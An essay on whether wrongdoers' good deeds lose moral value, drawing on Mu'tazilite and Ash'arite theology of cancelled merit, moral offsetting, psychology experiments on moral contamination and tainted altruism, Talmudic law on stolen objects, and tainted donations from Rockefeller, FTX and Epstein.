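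Maraz (2018), in *Fahreddin Râzî’nin Cübbâiler’in İhbat ve Tekfir Düşüncesine Eleştirisi*, works through the rules using units of desert. One believer has earned five units of reward and ten of punishment, and another has earned ten of reward and five of punishment. The last row of the table gives the view of the Mu'tazilites' critics, who rejected cancellation.

| | 5 of reward, 10 of punishment | 10 of reward, 5 of punishment |
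|---|---|---|
| Abu Ali | 10 of punishment | 10 of reward |
| Abu Hashim | 5 of punishment | 5 of reward |
| No cancellation | both stand: punishment for a time, unless God forgives, then reward | the same |

(The fourteenth-century Shi'i theologian al-Hilli reports Abu Ali differently, as holding that whatever a person does last cancels what came before. Maraz draws on works from the Mu'tazilites' own school, so his version is probably the better guide.)

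Abu Ali rejected deduction because reducing a sinner's punishment for his good deeds would itself be a reward, and the sinner would then be getting reward and punishment together. Abu Hashim thought his father's rule unjust. Under it, a sinner who has also done many difficult good deeds suffers as much as one who has committed the same sins and never done anything good. Abu Hashim thought the first man was actually worse off, because he had laboured for nothing. Abu Hashim also cited the Qur'an's promise that whoever does an atom's weight of good will see it. Abd al-Jabbar, a later Mu'tazilite, swore by God that Abu Hashim was right.

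The best-known opponents of the Mu'tazilites were the Ash'arites, named after al-Ash'ari, a former student of Abu Ali's. They agreed that unbelief destroys the reward for good deeds but denied that any lesser sin can. Maraz sets out the arguments of one Ash'arite, Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1209). Against Abu Ali, al-Razi imagines a man who worships God all his life, takes one sip of wine and dies. If the sip cancels everything, he is no better off than someone who never worshipped. Abu Ali's rule has this result only if a sip of wine outweighs a lifetime of worship, but al-Razi suspected that the Mu'tazilites did not really compare amounts, since they let one grave sin cancel a great many good deeds.

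Al-Razi's argument against Abu Hashim is subtler. If someone has earned twenty units of reward and then ten of punishment, the ten could cancel either half of the twenty, and there is no reason for them to cancel one half rather than the other. So they must cancel both halves or neither. Cancelling both would be unjust, so al-Razi concludes that they cancel neither. Al-Hilli uses a version of this argument.

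A wrong can be deducted from a person's total reward without anyone saying which units were lost, just as a bank can take £10 from an account containing £20 without anyone deciding which pounds it took. But the question of which units were lost does raise a problem about deeds. Suppose a man earned ten units by feeding an orphan and ten by returning a deposit, and a wrong then cancelled ten. Abu Hashim cannot say which deed has lost its reward. He can say only that the man now deserves less in all, so he must give up the idea that each good deed keeps a reward of its own.

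Al-Hilli adds that cancellation is "akin to injustice", a phrase from Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, whose book he is commenting on. If a man's sins outweigh his good deeds, he ends up like someone who never did any good. This is a fair objection to Abu Ali but not to Abu Hashim, who lets the good deeds reduce the punishment. Abu Hashim has more trouble with al-Hilli's other case, in which reward and punishment are exactly equal. The person then ends up like someone who has done neither good nor evil, and al-Hilli thinks no rational person would accept that. Abu Hashim could perhaps deny that the two are ever equal, but a person whose deeds came very close to balancing would still be almost indistinguishable from one who had hardly done anything.

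### Deserving two things at once

The Mu'tazilites needed cancellation because they thought that reward and punishment exclude each other. The things people deserve from one another rarely do. Al-Tusi thought someone could deserve praise and blame at the same time for different things, and al-Hilli compares this to obeying with one limb while disobeying with another. According to Maraz, even Abu Hashim allowed that a man could deserve thanks for a kindness while deserving punishment for a sin.

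So the patient can thank the murderer doctor for his help while a court sends him to prison for what he did to others, because he deserves both. The credit discussed earlier also belongs to single deeds, since it depends on why he did each one.

Some judgements concern a whole life, such as whether a wrongdoer was a good man or whether the world was better for his having lived. Silverstein (2006), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, separates these from judgements about deeds. He thinks that a good deed can offset the mark of a bad one, but that the moral worth of one action does not depend on the moral worth of another. This seems right, because we have to know how good or bad each deed was before we can sum up a life. If the total then changed those values, we would have to add them up again.

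### Two hundred patients saved and five killed

If the total is what matters most, the murderer doctor can make up for killing some patients by saving others. Suppose he has saved two hundred patients and killed five, and every life counts as one unit. Abu Ali's rule cancels his killings entirely, and Abu Hashim's leaves him with a net 195 lives saved. He could then kill another 195 patients and be no worse than a man who had never saved or harmed anyone.

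A defender of the balance will reply that killing a person is much worse than saving one is good. Suppose it takes a hundred rescues to make up for one killing. The doctor is three hundred rescues short, but he can make them up by working longer. After that, he could commit another murder for every hundred patients he saved without his balance becoming negative. The same is true at any finite rate of exchange. If the defender says instead that no number of rescues makes up for a murder, the doctor's two hundred rescues no longer count, and his balance is the same as that of a murderer who never saved anybody. Abu Hashim made this complaint about his father's rule.

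Present-day philosophers discuss similar questions under the name *moral offsetting*. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster describes Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of the harm to animals. Jeff calculates that giving an extra $200 to animal charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat causes, so he starts eating meat and gives the money. Foerster assumes that eating meat is wrong and distinguishes two things the donation might do. It might make the meat-eating permissible, or it might only mean that Jeff is no worse a person overall than if he had done neither.

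Foerster points out that some moral theories leave room for the doctor's rescues to make his murders permissible, though this is hard to believe. One theory holds that everything a person does is permissible as long as all his actions together do enough good over his life. If two hundred rescues are enough, the theory permits the murders. Another, called actualism, compares what would happen if a person did something with what would happen if he did not. If having to stop killing would make the doctor leave medicine, his rescues depend on his killings, and actualism seems to let him go on with both. Foerster notes that some philosophers reject actualist theories because of consequences like this. A Kantian, by contrast, would probably say that saving one person has no bearing on whether the doctor treated another merely as a means.

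The claim that the rescues keep him from being a worse person is less shocking, but the rescues are the wrong kind of deed to offset anything. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, takes offsetting to involve doing something one would only have done to make up for a wrong. The doctor was saving patients anyway, because it was his job. Foerster also considers the restriction that only deeds beyond the call of duty can offset a wrong. Someone can't make up for eating meat by not murdering people, however important it is not to murder. By the same reasoning, the doctor can't make up for killing some of his patients by treating the rest properly.

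A doctor who wanted to offset a murder would have to do something extra, such as paying for treatment that saves lives abroad. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex asks whether someone could kill an enemy and then offset it by giving enough money to save somebody else's life. One answer he reports is that the worse an act is, the less likely it is that committing and offsetting it will be the best option available. That may well be true, but the victim has a stronger objection to the murder than that the killer had a better option.

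### Debts to particular people

If I owe Anna £100 and give £100 to Ben, I still owe Anna £100. Ben may be poorer and more grateful, and the world may be better for my choice, but Anna can still ask for her money. She can also let me off, which Ben can't do. Wronging a person gives her a claim of this kind.

The theologians thought of every sin as an offence against God, but they still recognised that a wrong against another person requires making amends to the victim. *The Return*, a commentary on a Shi'i creed, holds that remorse and a resolve to stop are enough for many sins against God. A person who has done someone an injustice must also compensate the victim or the victim's heirs, or ask for forgiveness. The commentary does not list gifts to strangers as a way to meet this requirement.

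If carbon offsetting works, a passenger who pays to remove as much carbon as her flight emits leaves the atmosphere as it would have been, and nobody is worse off. Offsetting therefore only seems to be a counterexample, because there is no victim to repay. Jeff's donation is different, since it helps other animals and does nothing for those he eats. Foerster mentions a website that parodied carbon offsets by comparing them to offsets for cheating on one's partner. The parody is funny because other people's fidelity does nothing for the partner who was cheated on.

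The murderer doctor can never make amends to the people he killed. He can give their families the truth and money, and accept his punishment, but he can never fully make up for what he did. If the families asked him to pay for a clinic in the victims' memory, his help to strangers would also be a way of making amends to the families. If he founded the clinic on his own initiative and announced that he was now even, they would be right to be angry, though the clinic would still do good and he might deserve some credit for it.

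### What a later murder can change

One might think the murder the doctor committed in June changes the March rescue itself, what people know about it, or what he deserves.

His later killing cannot change the rescue. He saw that a patient was dying and treated him, and that will always be true. Later events allow new descriptions of the rescue, such as "the last life he saved before he killed", but we learn nothing more from them about how or why he acted in March. Even the Mu'tazilites did not think that sins undo deeds. According to Maraz, Abd al-Jabbar insisted that cancellation removes the benefit of an act, not the act itself.

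The murder can change what people know about the rescue. Detectives might discover that the doctor was already planning the murder in March and had saved that patient to win the ward's trust. People would then rightly think less of the rescue, though his motive for it had been the same all along. The murder could also mislead them, because a man who kills in June may have had no thought of it in March.

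A wrong does change what the wrongdoer deserves, since he now deserves punishment. He may also forfeit things he had earned, such as his licence to practise, and those who gave him an honour may decide to withdraw it. Al-Hilli suggests another way to understand some of these losses. He holds that a believer deserves a reward in the afterlife only if his faith lasts until death. On this view, someone who abandons his faith loses nothing that he had unconditionally earned, just as an employee who leaves in June has no claim to a bonus for staff who stay until December.

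Some human rewards have conditions like this. A patient's gratitude doesn't seem to, because he thanks the doctor for saving him, not for promising to behave well afterwards. If he learned about the murders, he might never want to see the doctor again, but he would have no reason to think the doctor hadn't been kind to him in March.

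## How people judge good deeds by bad people

A patient may think less of his rescue once he learns that his doctor is a murderer, whether or not he has good reason to. Psychologists have measured how much people do this. They test whether people believe the character claim and the motive claim, not whether either claim is true.

### The man who saved the kitten

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, gave 68 Americans a story about a man called Leonard. On a walk, he comes across a burning building and a child crying because her kitten is trapped inside. He runs in "without thinking and completely on impulse" and brings the kitten out. Some readers learned nothing else about him, some learned that he worked for an organisation that helps homeless people, and some learned that he had raped and assaulted seven women. All of them then rated how moral it was for Leonard to run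 into the building, on a seven-point scale from "not moral at all" to "extremely moral".

The motive claim and the connection claim probably don't apply to this story, because Leonard has no time to form a plan and saving the kitten has nothing to do with the rapes. If readers rate the rapist lower, his record is the obvious explanation.

On average, readers gave the unknown man 6.22, the charity worker 6.46 and the rapist 5.44. The small difference between the charity worker and the unknown man could easily be due to chance. Protzko and Schooler then compared the unknown man with the rapist in three more samples.

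| Readers | Unknown man | Serial rapist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (including the charity worker's group) | 6.22 | 5.44 | 0.78 |
| 247 | 5.18 | 4.72 | 0.46 |
| 314 | 5.92 | 5.37 | 0.55 |
| 162 | 5.99 | 5.53 | 0.46 |

A terrible record lowers Leonard's score by about half a point, but the rapist's average is above the middle of the scale every time. For the 314 readers, 5 on the scale was labelled "morally good", and the rapist scored 5.37. The average reader therefore doesn't think a bad man's good deed is bad. At most, they think it is less good than the same deed by someone else. The rapist's scores were also more spread out than the unknown man's in all four samples, which may mean that some readers marked him down heavily while others ignored his record.

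Suspicion that Leonard had something to gain seems to explain only part of the effect. In the first sample, two judges read people's explanations for their marks and found nobody who thought he had any aim except saving the kitten. Protzko and Schooler asked the 314 readers directly whether he had another motive. About 97 per cent said no for the unknown man and 84 per cent for the rapist. When the researchers left out everyone who suspected another motive, the effect shrank by about a quarter.

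Another possibility is that readers marked the rescue down because they had no other way to say that Leonard was a terrible person. Protzko and Schooler cite an earlier finding that people rated a company's sweets as worse if they believed it marketed cigarettes to children, unless they could criticise the company itself. So the researchers gave half of the 162 readers a space for further comments. This made no clear difference to the gap, although the sample was small and the data favoured "no difference" by only about two to one. Many of the readers who used the space wrote that Leonard's past and his rescue were separate and shouldn't affect each other.

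### Worse records and better deeds

Protzko and Schooler next varied both the man's record and his good deed, showing each of 1,512 readers one record and one deed. The man, now called Matt, talks in the theatre, sticks up his middle finger at people behind their backs, sells drugs to adults, left his spouse because the spouse lost a job, or has raped several women. A sixth group learned nothing about him. On impulse, he then gives his only penny to a homeless man, holds a door for an elderly woman, chases a purse snatcher and recovers the purse, or pulls a child out of the way of a speeding car.

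The worse Matt's record was, the lower the marks readers gave for the penny, the door and the purse. Talking in the theatre made no difference, but the rude gesture was enough to lower the mark for the penny. His record had no reliable effect on the marks for the child. Protzko and Schooler suggest that this deed may be so good that nothing can contaminate it. Every group also gave it more than 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for differences, but a statistical correction for this still showed no reliable effect.

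Some readers did see bad motives in these stories, according to their comments. One thought that a rapist who holds a door for an old woman is "only putting on a show". Another expected Matt to keep the purse he recovers, which is possible because the story doesn't say he returns it. A reader of the version in which the rapist saves a child wrote that saving a child is acceptable whoever does it. Suspicion may help explain why the man's record mattered for the smaller deeds, since it is hard to think of an ulterior motive for pulling a child away from a car.

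In a separate experiment, a good record did not make a bad act seem less bad. The 206 participants read about a man who collides with a running child. In one version he is angry, sees nobody around, and shoves the child to the ground, breaking the child's arm. In the other, the child falls by accident. Participants thought the deliberate shove just as immoral and blameworthy whether the man was a rapist, a volunteer at a homeless shelter or a stranger. They did think the volunteer was less likely to do it again, at 60 per cent, against 79 per cent for the stranger and 87 per cent for the rapist. Each group had only about 34 people, and Protzko and Schooler say they can't rule out a small effect.

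The last experiment, with 1,500 people, tested whether readers consider a person's record only because they assume that a researcher wouldn't mention it without a reason. The researchers told half the readers that a computer had picked the fact about the person at random. The fact was either that the person had brown hair or that the person had divorced a spouse who had lost a job. The divorce lowered the rating for chasing a purse snatcher from 6.28 to 6.08, and telling readers about the computer made no difference.

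These readers had also filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard. The record mattered less to those who enjoy it more, and it made no detectable difference to roughly the top quarter. Protzko and Schooler conclude that most people have a gut reaction against the idea of a bad person doing good, and that reflective people overcome it. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The link was barely statistically significant, and the researchers only compared people who say they like thinking with people who don't, without asking anyone to reflect.

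### What "how moral was it?" measures

The question "how moral was it for Leonard to run into the building?" could be about whether he was permitted to, how much good he did, or how much credit he earns. Readers were not grading permissibility, since they gave the penny an average of 3.78 and the rescue of the child 6.43, although Matt was as free to do one as the other. A scale that goes up to "extremely moral" encourages people to rate how admirable something is. Protzko and Schooler sometimes write that the act is less good and sometimes that the man gets less credit for it.

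If readers are rating how much credit Leonard deserves, their ratings don't conflict with the view that the rescue was simply the right thing to do. They may conflict with the right-reasons account of moral worth, on which Leonard's crimes can't reduce his credit if the child's distress moved him as it would have moved anyone else. In the last experiment, the researchers asked "How morally good was it to chase down the purse snatcher?", which doesn't mention who did it, and the gap was only 0.2 points. But they also changed the wrong from rape to leaving a spouse, so it is unclear whether the new wording narrowed the gap.

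Asking about the person and the deed separately is cleaner. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), psychologists told 238 students about two men, one with revolting habits, such as enjoying the smell of faeces, and one with odd habits, such as collecting and discarding mundane objects. One of the men then buys dinner for a penniless stranger and eats with him. Students rated the man who did this as less moral if he was the disgusting one (5.81 out of 7, against 6.22 for the odd one), but they rated his deed as no less moral or praiseworthy.

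Revolting habits aren't crimes, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only effects about as large as the one Protzko and Schooler found among their 314 readers, so they could have missed a smaller one. Still, the result is consistent with people rating a deed lower partly because nobody has asked them to judge the man.

### Good deeds by people who seem cold

Opinions of the deed and of the person can also move in opposite directions. Uhlmann and Zhu argue that when people hear about an act, they judge whether it is permissible and also use it as information about whoever did it.

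In the experiments reported in *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing* (Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum, 2013), people thought it was morally right to throw a dying man overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking, but they thought badly of the motives and character of anyone who did it. They also praised a hospital administrator's decision to buy equipment the hospital needed instead of funding a child's expensive operation, but thought the administrator lacked empathy.

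A later example compares two jobs rather than terrible choices like these, about which anyone might have mixed feelings. One woman works in a cancer laboratory, where she exposes mice to radiation to give them tumours and then injects them with experimental drugs. Another works in an expensive pet shop, where she shampoos gerbils and ties bows on them. The original study had only 79 participants, but Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues, in *The Pipeline Project*, had independent laboratories repeat it with 3,016. Participants compared the two women on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as a tie. The average was 2.21 for whose work was more praiseworthy and did more for society, strongly in favour of the cancer researcher. It was 4.45 for who was kinder and more caring, slightly in favour of the pet shop worker.

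Both averages came from the same people, looking at both women at once, so confusion is unlikely to explain them. Ordinary people can think that one person does better things and another is a better person, much as Ross said they could. This also suggests that Protzko and Schooler's readers could have judged Leonard's rescue separately from his character if they had wanted to.

*Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes two women who each find a wallet full of cash and return it. One badly wants to keep the money but resists, while the other doesn't want to keep it. Across several such stories, between 72 and 78 per cent of people judged the tempted person less virtuous. To make this result harder to get, the researchers had based some of the stories on ones that other participants wrote as examples in which the struggler would be more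 virtuous.

Most people would therefore probably think less of the doctor who hates her patient but treats him properly out of duty than of a colleague with no grudge. But McManus and colleagues asked which person was more virtuous, and someone who prefers the untempted woman can still give the tempted one full credit for returning the wallet. The preference may also depend on the temptation. McManus and colleagues report that Starmans and Bloom found the opposite in 2016, when adults read about children who wanted to go out to play but tidied up their toys as promised.

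### Charity that pays

In a story used by Newman and Cain in 2014, Frank Mulberry owns a chain of department stores and wants good publicity. To get it, he spends several million dollars on advertising in one version and gives a similar sum to a children's hospital in the other. Newman and Cain reported that people think less of him when he gives the money to the hospital, and called this "tainted altruism".

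In *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments with 501 Americans, after publicly registering their plans. Readers rated how ethical Mulberry was, how much they approved of his behaviour, and how much they liked him, each on a nine-point scale. His average rating was 6.76 as an advertiser and 5.28 as a donor, a very large difference by the standards of such research. Readers also thought the advertiser had come closer than the donor to acting as altruistically as he could.

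Other readers were also told how else Mulberry could have used the money. The donor's readers learned that he could have spent it on advertising, which would have helped his company as much and the hospital not at all. The advertiser's readers learned that he could have given it to charity. The order then reversed, with 6.56 for the donor and 5.58 for the advertiser. The added remark changed what readers compared Mulberry with, but not what he did or why. Without it, they presumably compared the donor with a generous man and the advertiser with other businessmen.

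This is an extreme form of the motive claim, and the reversal is a good reason not to trust it. Someone who thinks the gift was worse than the advertisement should still think so when reminded that the advertisement was the alternative.

Part of the complaint still holds after the reminder, though. Alcala and colleagues also asked how deceptive Mulberry was. The donor scored 5.06 and the advertiser 3.36, and the reminder lowered the donor's score only to 4.34. An advertisement is openly an attempt to sell things, whereas a gift to a hospital looks like kindness, so a man who gives for publicity gets some admiration he hasn't earned. Readers can reasonably hold this against him and still be glad that he chose the hospital.

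Schweinsberg and colleagues found something similar with 3,133 people and an invented furniture company. On a nine-point scale of trust, the company scored 6.35 if it gave $200,000 to cancer research, 5.23 if it gave nothing, and 4.35 if it made the donation and then spent $2 million advertising it. The scenario resembles a real case from 1999, when the tobacco company Philip Morris gave $115 million to charities such as shelters for battered women and spent $150 million on a campaign about its generosity. In this study too, participants were rating the company and not the gift, which paid for as much research whether or not it was advertised.

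People also care far more about motive than about amount when judging a helper. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* (Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson, 2020) varied the motive and the amount of help in ten stories, tested in Sweden and the United States. In one, a man volunteers at a soup kitchen for either two or ten hours a week, either to contribute to his community or because a girl he likes works there. Across the stories, giving about five times as much help hardly changed people's opinion of the helper, while mixed motives clearly lowered it.

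This is harmless when people are only forming impressions, but it can hurt people who need help. In the second experiment that Alcala and colleagues repeated, participants imagined that they ran either a charity or a corporation and had to hire someone to raise money. One candidate would take a share of whatever he raised. Participants who imagined running the charity were more willing than the others to reject him for a rival who would raise less, giving up money for their own cause to avoid someone who would profit from it.

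### When a record is evidence of motive

Whether it is a mistake to rate a good deed lower because a bad person did it depends partly on how much the reader knows about the deed. In real life we usually see what people do but have to guess why, so their past behavior is useful evidence of their motives.

Suppose two businessmen each give £10,000 to a children's hospital, one with a clean record and the other with a conviction for fraud. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 businessmen with clean records are currently hiding a crime, compared with 500 of every 1,000 convicted fraudsters. Three in ten of those hiding a crime make a donation like this to look respectable, and one in ten of the others make one out of kindness.

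Among the 1,000 men with clean records, 6 will donate to cover something up and 98 will donate out of kindness, so the chance that a donation is a cover is 6 in 104, or about 6 per cent. Among the fraudsters, 150 will donate as a cover and 50 out of kindness, so the chance is 75 per cent. Suppose a reader would rate a kind donation 6 out of 7 and a cover 2. If she doesn't know which she is looking at, she should weight the two ratings by their chances, which gives 5.8 for the man with the clean record and 3 for the fraudster.

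She marks the fraudster's gift down by almost three points, but she doesn't believe the character claim. She would give a kind donation 6 whoever made it. His record changes only how likely she thinks it is that this donation was kind. If she learned that he gave anonymously and had nothing to hide, she should raise the mark to 6, whereas someone who believed the character claim would keep it low.

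This reasoning also explains why a good record might not soften a bad deed. Bad people often have a reason to fake good motives, but hardly anyone has a reason to pretend to be cruel by breaking a child's arm. In the story about the shove, the man is also described as angry and thinking nobody was looking, so his years at the shelter add little information about why he did it.

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, propose using mathematical models of learning to study how people infer someone's character from his choices and use that inference to judge his later acts. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) reports evidence that people do this. In two studies, each with 40 participants, people watched fictional "deciders" choose whether to take extra money in return for giving a stranger more electric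 shocks. Good deciders required about £2.43 for each extra shock, and bad ones only 40p. When both made the same choice, participants judged the bad decider slightly more harshly, although the difference was clear only in the second study. Both blame and praise also depended more on the number of shocks when the decider was bad.

The harsher verdict has some justification in this case. Even if both deciders refuse 30p to shock a stranger, the bad one would have accepted 50p and the good one wouldn't. The bad decider's earlier choices show how little he cares about the stranger's pain, and that same concern is why he refuses now. We can infer much less from Leonard's rapes, horrible as they are, about why he went into a burning building for a kitten.

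Protzko and Schooler wrote "without thinking and completely on impulse" to rule out the reasoning about the two businessmen, since Leonard had no time to plan a cover. If anything, the detail is evidence in his favour. McManus and colleagues cite research in which people judged someone who returned a lost wallet at once more favourably than someone who thought about it first. A reader who accepts the story as written should therefore put the chance of a bad motive close to zero. If she puts it at 1 per cent and uses the same marks as before, Leonard loses 0.04 of a point instead of half a point.

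Readers may not have accepted the story as written. If the rescue earns a 6 without an ulterior motive and a 2 with one, a one-in-eight chance that Leonard had such a motive is enough to lower the mark by half a point. Somebody with that much doubt would honestly answer "no" when asked whether he had another motive, so a yes-or-no question can't detect it. People have good reason to distrust rapists and may be unable to set that distrust aside for a story. In that case, their marks come from a sensible habit that doesn't fit this example. If they had no such doubt, they were marking the rescue down for something unrelated to it, which is a mistake unless some version of the character claim is true.

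### What the ratings can settle

Protzko and Schooler say that studies like theirs show only people's intuitions about morality, not what is good or bad. They also decline to call the effect an error, because they don't think that moral judgements of this kind necessarily have correct answers. But a reader who lowers her opinion of Mulberry's gift and raises it again when she hears about the alternative has contradicted herself. She has learned nothing new about the gift, so at least one of her two opinions must be wrong.

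The ratings are more useful for testing what philosophers say about common sense. If someone defends the character claim by saying that everyone feels a murderer's kindness is worthless, the readers who gave a serial rapist more than 5 out of 7 are evidence against that. The half-point gap also shows that ordinary people don't care only about the deed.

But neither the gap nor its explanation shows whether Leonard's record makes his rescue less good. Even if Protzko and Schooler are right that the lower mark comes from a gut reaction, the mark could still be correct, just as people's gut reaction against torture is correct. The reason to doubt the lower mark is that nobody who gives it can point to anything wrong with the rescue. Even if all 1,512 readers had marked Matt down, they would still have had to say what was wrong with holding the door.

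## Gifts, honours and good deeds tied to a wrong

The thieving doctor's cure is open to an obvious objection, because the drug she used belonged to another patient who also needed it. The connection claim is most convincing in a case like this, but a deed can be connected to a wrong in several ways, and some matter more than others.

The wrong may supply what the deed uses, as the theft supplied the drug, or the money for it, as when a doctor who has grown rich on fraudulent bills opens a free clinic. The deed may also serve the wrong, as when the tyrant rescues the man he means to torture, or when the murderer doctor cures a patient to avoid suspicion. If the deed and the wrong have only the person who did them in common, as when the murderer doctor saves a patient out of pity, the connection claim doesn't apply.

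### The stolen palm branch

The rabbis of the Talmud, the main collection of Jewish legal debate, considered whether a stolen object can be used to fulfil a commandment. One case they discussed was the palm branch that Jews are commanded to take up with three other plants during the autumn festival of Sukkot. A stolen branch is unacceptable on the first day because Leviticus tells people to take the plants "for yourselves", which the rabbis understood to mean from their own property. Sefaria's *Can One Perform A Mitzvah With Something Stolen?* translates Rabbi Yohanan's explanation that it is unacceptable on the other days too, because the person using it would be fulfilling a commandment by means of a transgression. The prophet Malachi mentions stolen animals alongside lame ones as unfit offerings, and Rabbi Yohanan reasons that a stolen thing, like a lame animal, can never become fit, even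 if the owner has given up hope of recovering it. Another rabbi, Samuel, disagreed. He reasoned that a borrowed branch is acceptable after the first day, so a stolen one is too.

Mishnah Yomit, a study guide, gives two readings of Rabbi Yohanan's rule. The stolen branch is unfit either because the theft made it possible to fulfil the commandment or because the transgression happens at the moment of fulfilment. According to the Dafyomi study notes, the medieval commentator Ritva took the narrower view, applying the rule only where fulfilling the commandment itself causes the transgression. One of his examples is a man who designates someone else's branch as his festival branch and thereby acquires it under Jewish law.

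The thieving doctor's cure is hard to defend as a good deed on either reading. She could have returned the stolen drug at any time until she injected it. The injection finally deprives the other patient of it, so she cures one patient and wrongs the other in a single act. A doctor who steals a car to reach a dying man also needs the theft, but treating the man takes nothing more from the car's owner. Once he arrives, he should obviously treat the man and then return the car.

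Unlike the stolen palm branch, the stolen drug benefits someone. In Rabbi Yohanan's view, a man who takes up a stolen branch has not fulfilled the commandment, and since the ritual has no human beneficiary, he has achieved nothing. The doctor's patient recovers, so her act can be wrong because of what it took from someone else and still do him a great deal of good.

### Rockefeller's $100,000

In 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran missions and schools abroad for the Congregationalist churches, announced a gift of $100,000 from John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. A historian of American religion, writing in The Conversation, puts this at about $2.7 million in recent money. Libson (2016) recounts in *Faith in Money* that dozens of Congregationalist ministers denounced the board within days for accepting the gift. Their reason, quoted in *Tainted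 Money* (1905), a newspaper item from that March, was that Standard Oil stood "under repeated and recent formidable indictments". Critics accused the company of extracting secret rebates from the railways and using them to ruin its competitors.

Washington Gladden, an Ohio pastor, led the campaign. Conley's *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?* describes the motion Gladden put to the board in Seattle that September, which opposed both asking for and accepting money from morally questionable sources. According to *Applauded, but Voted Down* (1905), the audience was enthusiastic, but the board voted against discussing tainted money any further. Before the vote, Gladden's opponents asked him many hostile questions, and he answered that it was for the board to decide whether money was tainted.

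If the critics were right about Standard Oil, Rockefeller's gift came from the proceeds of its wrongs. But the company had also sold a great deal of oil to willing customers, and nobody could have said which part of the $100,000 came from which ruined competitor. The demand to return the money was therefore rather strange, because the board could only have returned it to Rockefeller, who in Gladden's view had less right to it than anyone. Defenders of the gift asked whether the money wasn't better spent on missionary work than on luxuries for Rockefeller.

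The best answer to them is that a church that lives on an oil magnate's money may find it hard to criticise the oil business. The Disciples of Christ, another Protestant denomination, tried a middle course. According to *Missionary Board Decides to Take "Tainted Money"*, their mission board kept a gift from Rockefeller on the condition that it would not ask him for more, and refused a wealthy oil man's request to send the money back. This limits the board's dependence on Rockefeller, but it is an odd position for anyone who thinks the money itself is bad.

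Others refused outright. The Record-Herald's *Rockefeller Millions for Children Spurned* (1906) reports that Judge Lindsey of the Denver juvenile court turned down $5 million for a national children's association. Rockefeller had made the offer while hiding from deputy sheriffs trying to serve him with a subpoena. Whatever he intended, a well-known judge's gratitude could obviously help a man avoiding the courts, so the offer looked like a way to protect himself as well as a gift of ill-gotten money.

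### Giving away other people's deposits

The gifts from FTX are much closer to the stolen branch. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded this cryptocurrency exchange, gave away many millions of dollars before it went bankrupt in November 2022. He had been using customers' money, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The bankrupt company's managers asked the recipients to return the gifts. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York agreed to return $550,000. Effective Ventures agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. This charity housed several projects of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

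Here the people with a claim could be identified, along with their account balances. Their claim didn't depend on whether the recipients had done anything wrong. A museum that takes a cheque from an apparently solvent businessman is not complicit in his fraud, but it still has his customers' money. Likewise, bankruptcy law often allows gifts from an insolvent giver to be recovered even if the recipient acted in good faith, because the recipient gave nothing in exchange.

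The argument that the money was doing good is weakest in this case, because if it allowed a charity to keep the customers' deposits, it would also have allowed the charity to take them from the customers directly. A charity that had already spent the money in good faith has a better excuse for not repaying it, since it may have nothing left to return, just as the thieving doctor's patient can't give back a drug he has already taken. But a charity ought to return any of the money it still has, as the patient ought to return an unused dose.

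### Epstein and MIT

Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier, pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution and to soliciting prostitution. He died in custody in 2019, after federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hired lawyers to investigate his gifts to it. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten donations between 2002 and 2017, totalling $850,000. Nine of them, totalling $750,000, came after his conviction.

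Epstein had made his fortune in finance, so these gifts do not seem to have been the proceeds of his sexual crimes. The gifts were connected to the crimes by what he could hope to get in return. Some universities had stopped taking his money. Harvard barred his gifts after his guilty plea, according to Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* (2026). In 2012 he sent MIT two payments of $50,000 for the work of Seth Lloyd, a professor there, and told Lloyd that he wanted "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave the staff who processed the money the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's.

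The next year Epstein sent $100,000 to Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, and three senior administrators found out about Epstein's conviction. They nearly returned the money, but decided to keep it and to accept more as long as the gifts were small, unrestricted and anonymous. They also stopped the usual letter of thanks from MIT's president. Braceras and colleagues found that the administrators acted in good faith and wanted to pay for research while denying Epstein the chance to "whitewash" his reputation.

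Epstein still benefited from the gifts. His websites advertised his support for MIT, and his foundation issued press releases claiming credit for MIT projects that he hadn't funded. He visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017. The gifts were supposed to be unrestricted, but $300,000 went to support a researcher whom he had introduced to Ito. The administrators who had set the conditions didn't know about the visits, and they didn't reconsider the arrangement when he broke its terms.

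The limit on the size of Epstein's gifts also did not cover gifts he might arrange from other donors. In 2014 he claimed to have arranged two anonymous donations to the Media Lab, $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Gates's representatives told the lawyers that his support for MIT had always been independent of Epstein, and the lawyers could not settle whether Epstein had arranged Black's gift. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents on Epstein, following a release by a congressional committee in November 2025. *New emails show Epstein's ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes emails in which Epstein asked one of Gates's advisers whether MIT had received its donation, and the adviser replied that the payment would go out any day. In other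 emails, Ito forwarded Epstein a question about whether Black wanted to be anonymous, and asked him about the unpaid part of Black's pledge. The emails appear to contradict what Gates's representatives said. They suggest that Epstein acted as a go-between for gifts much larger than his own, though not that the money was his.

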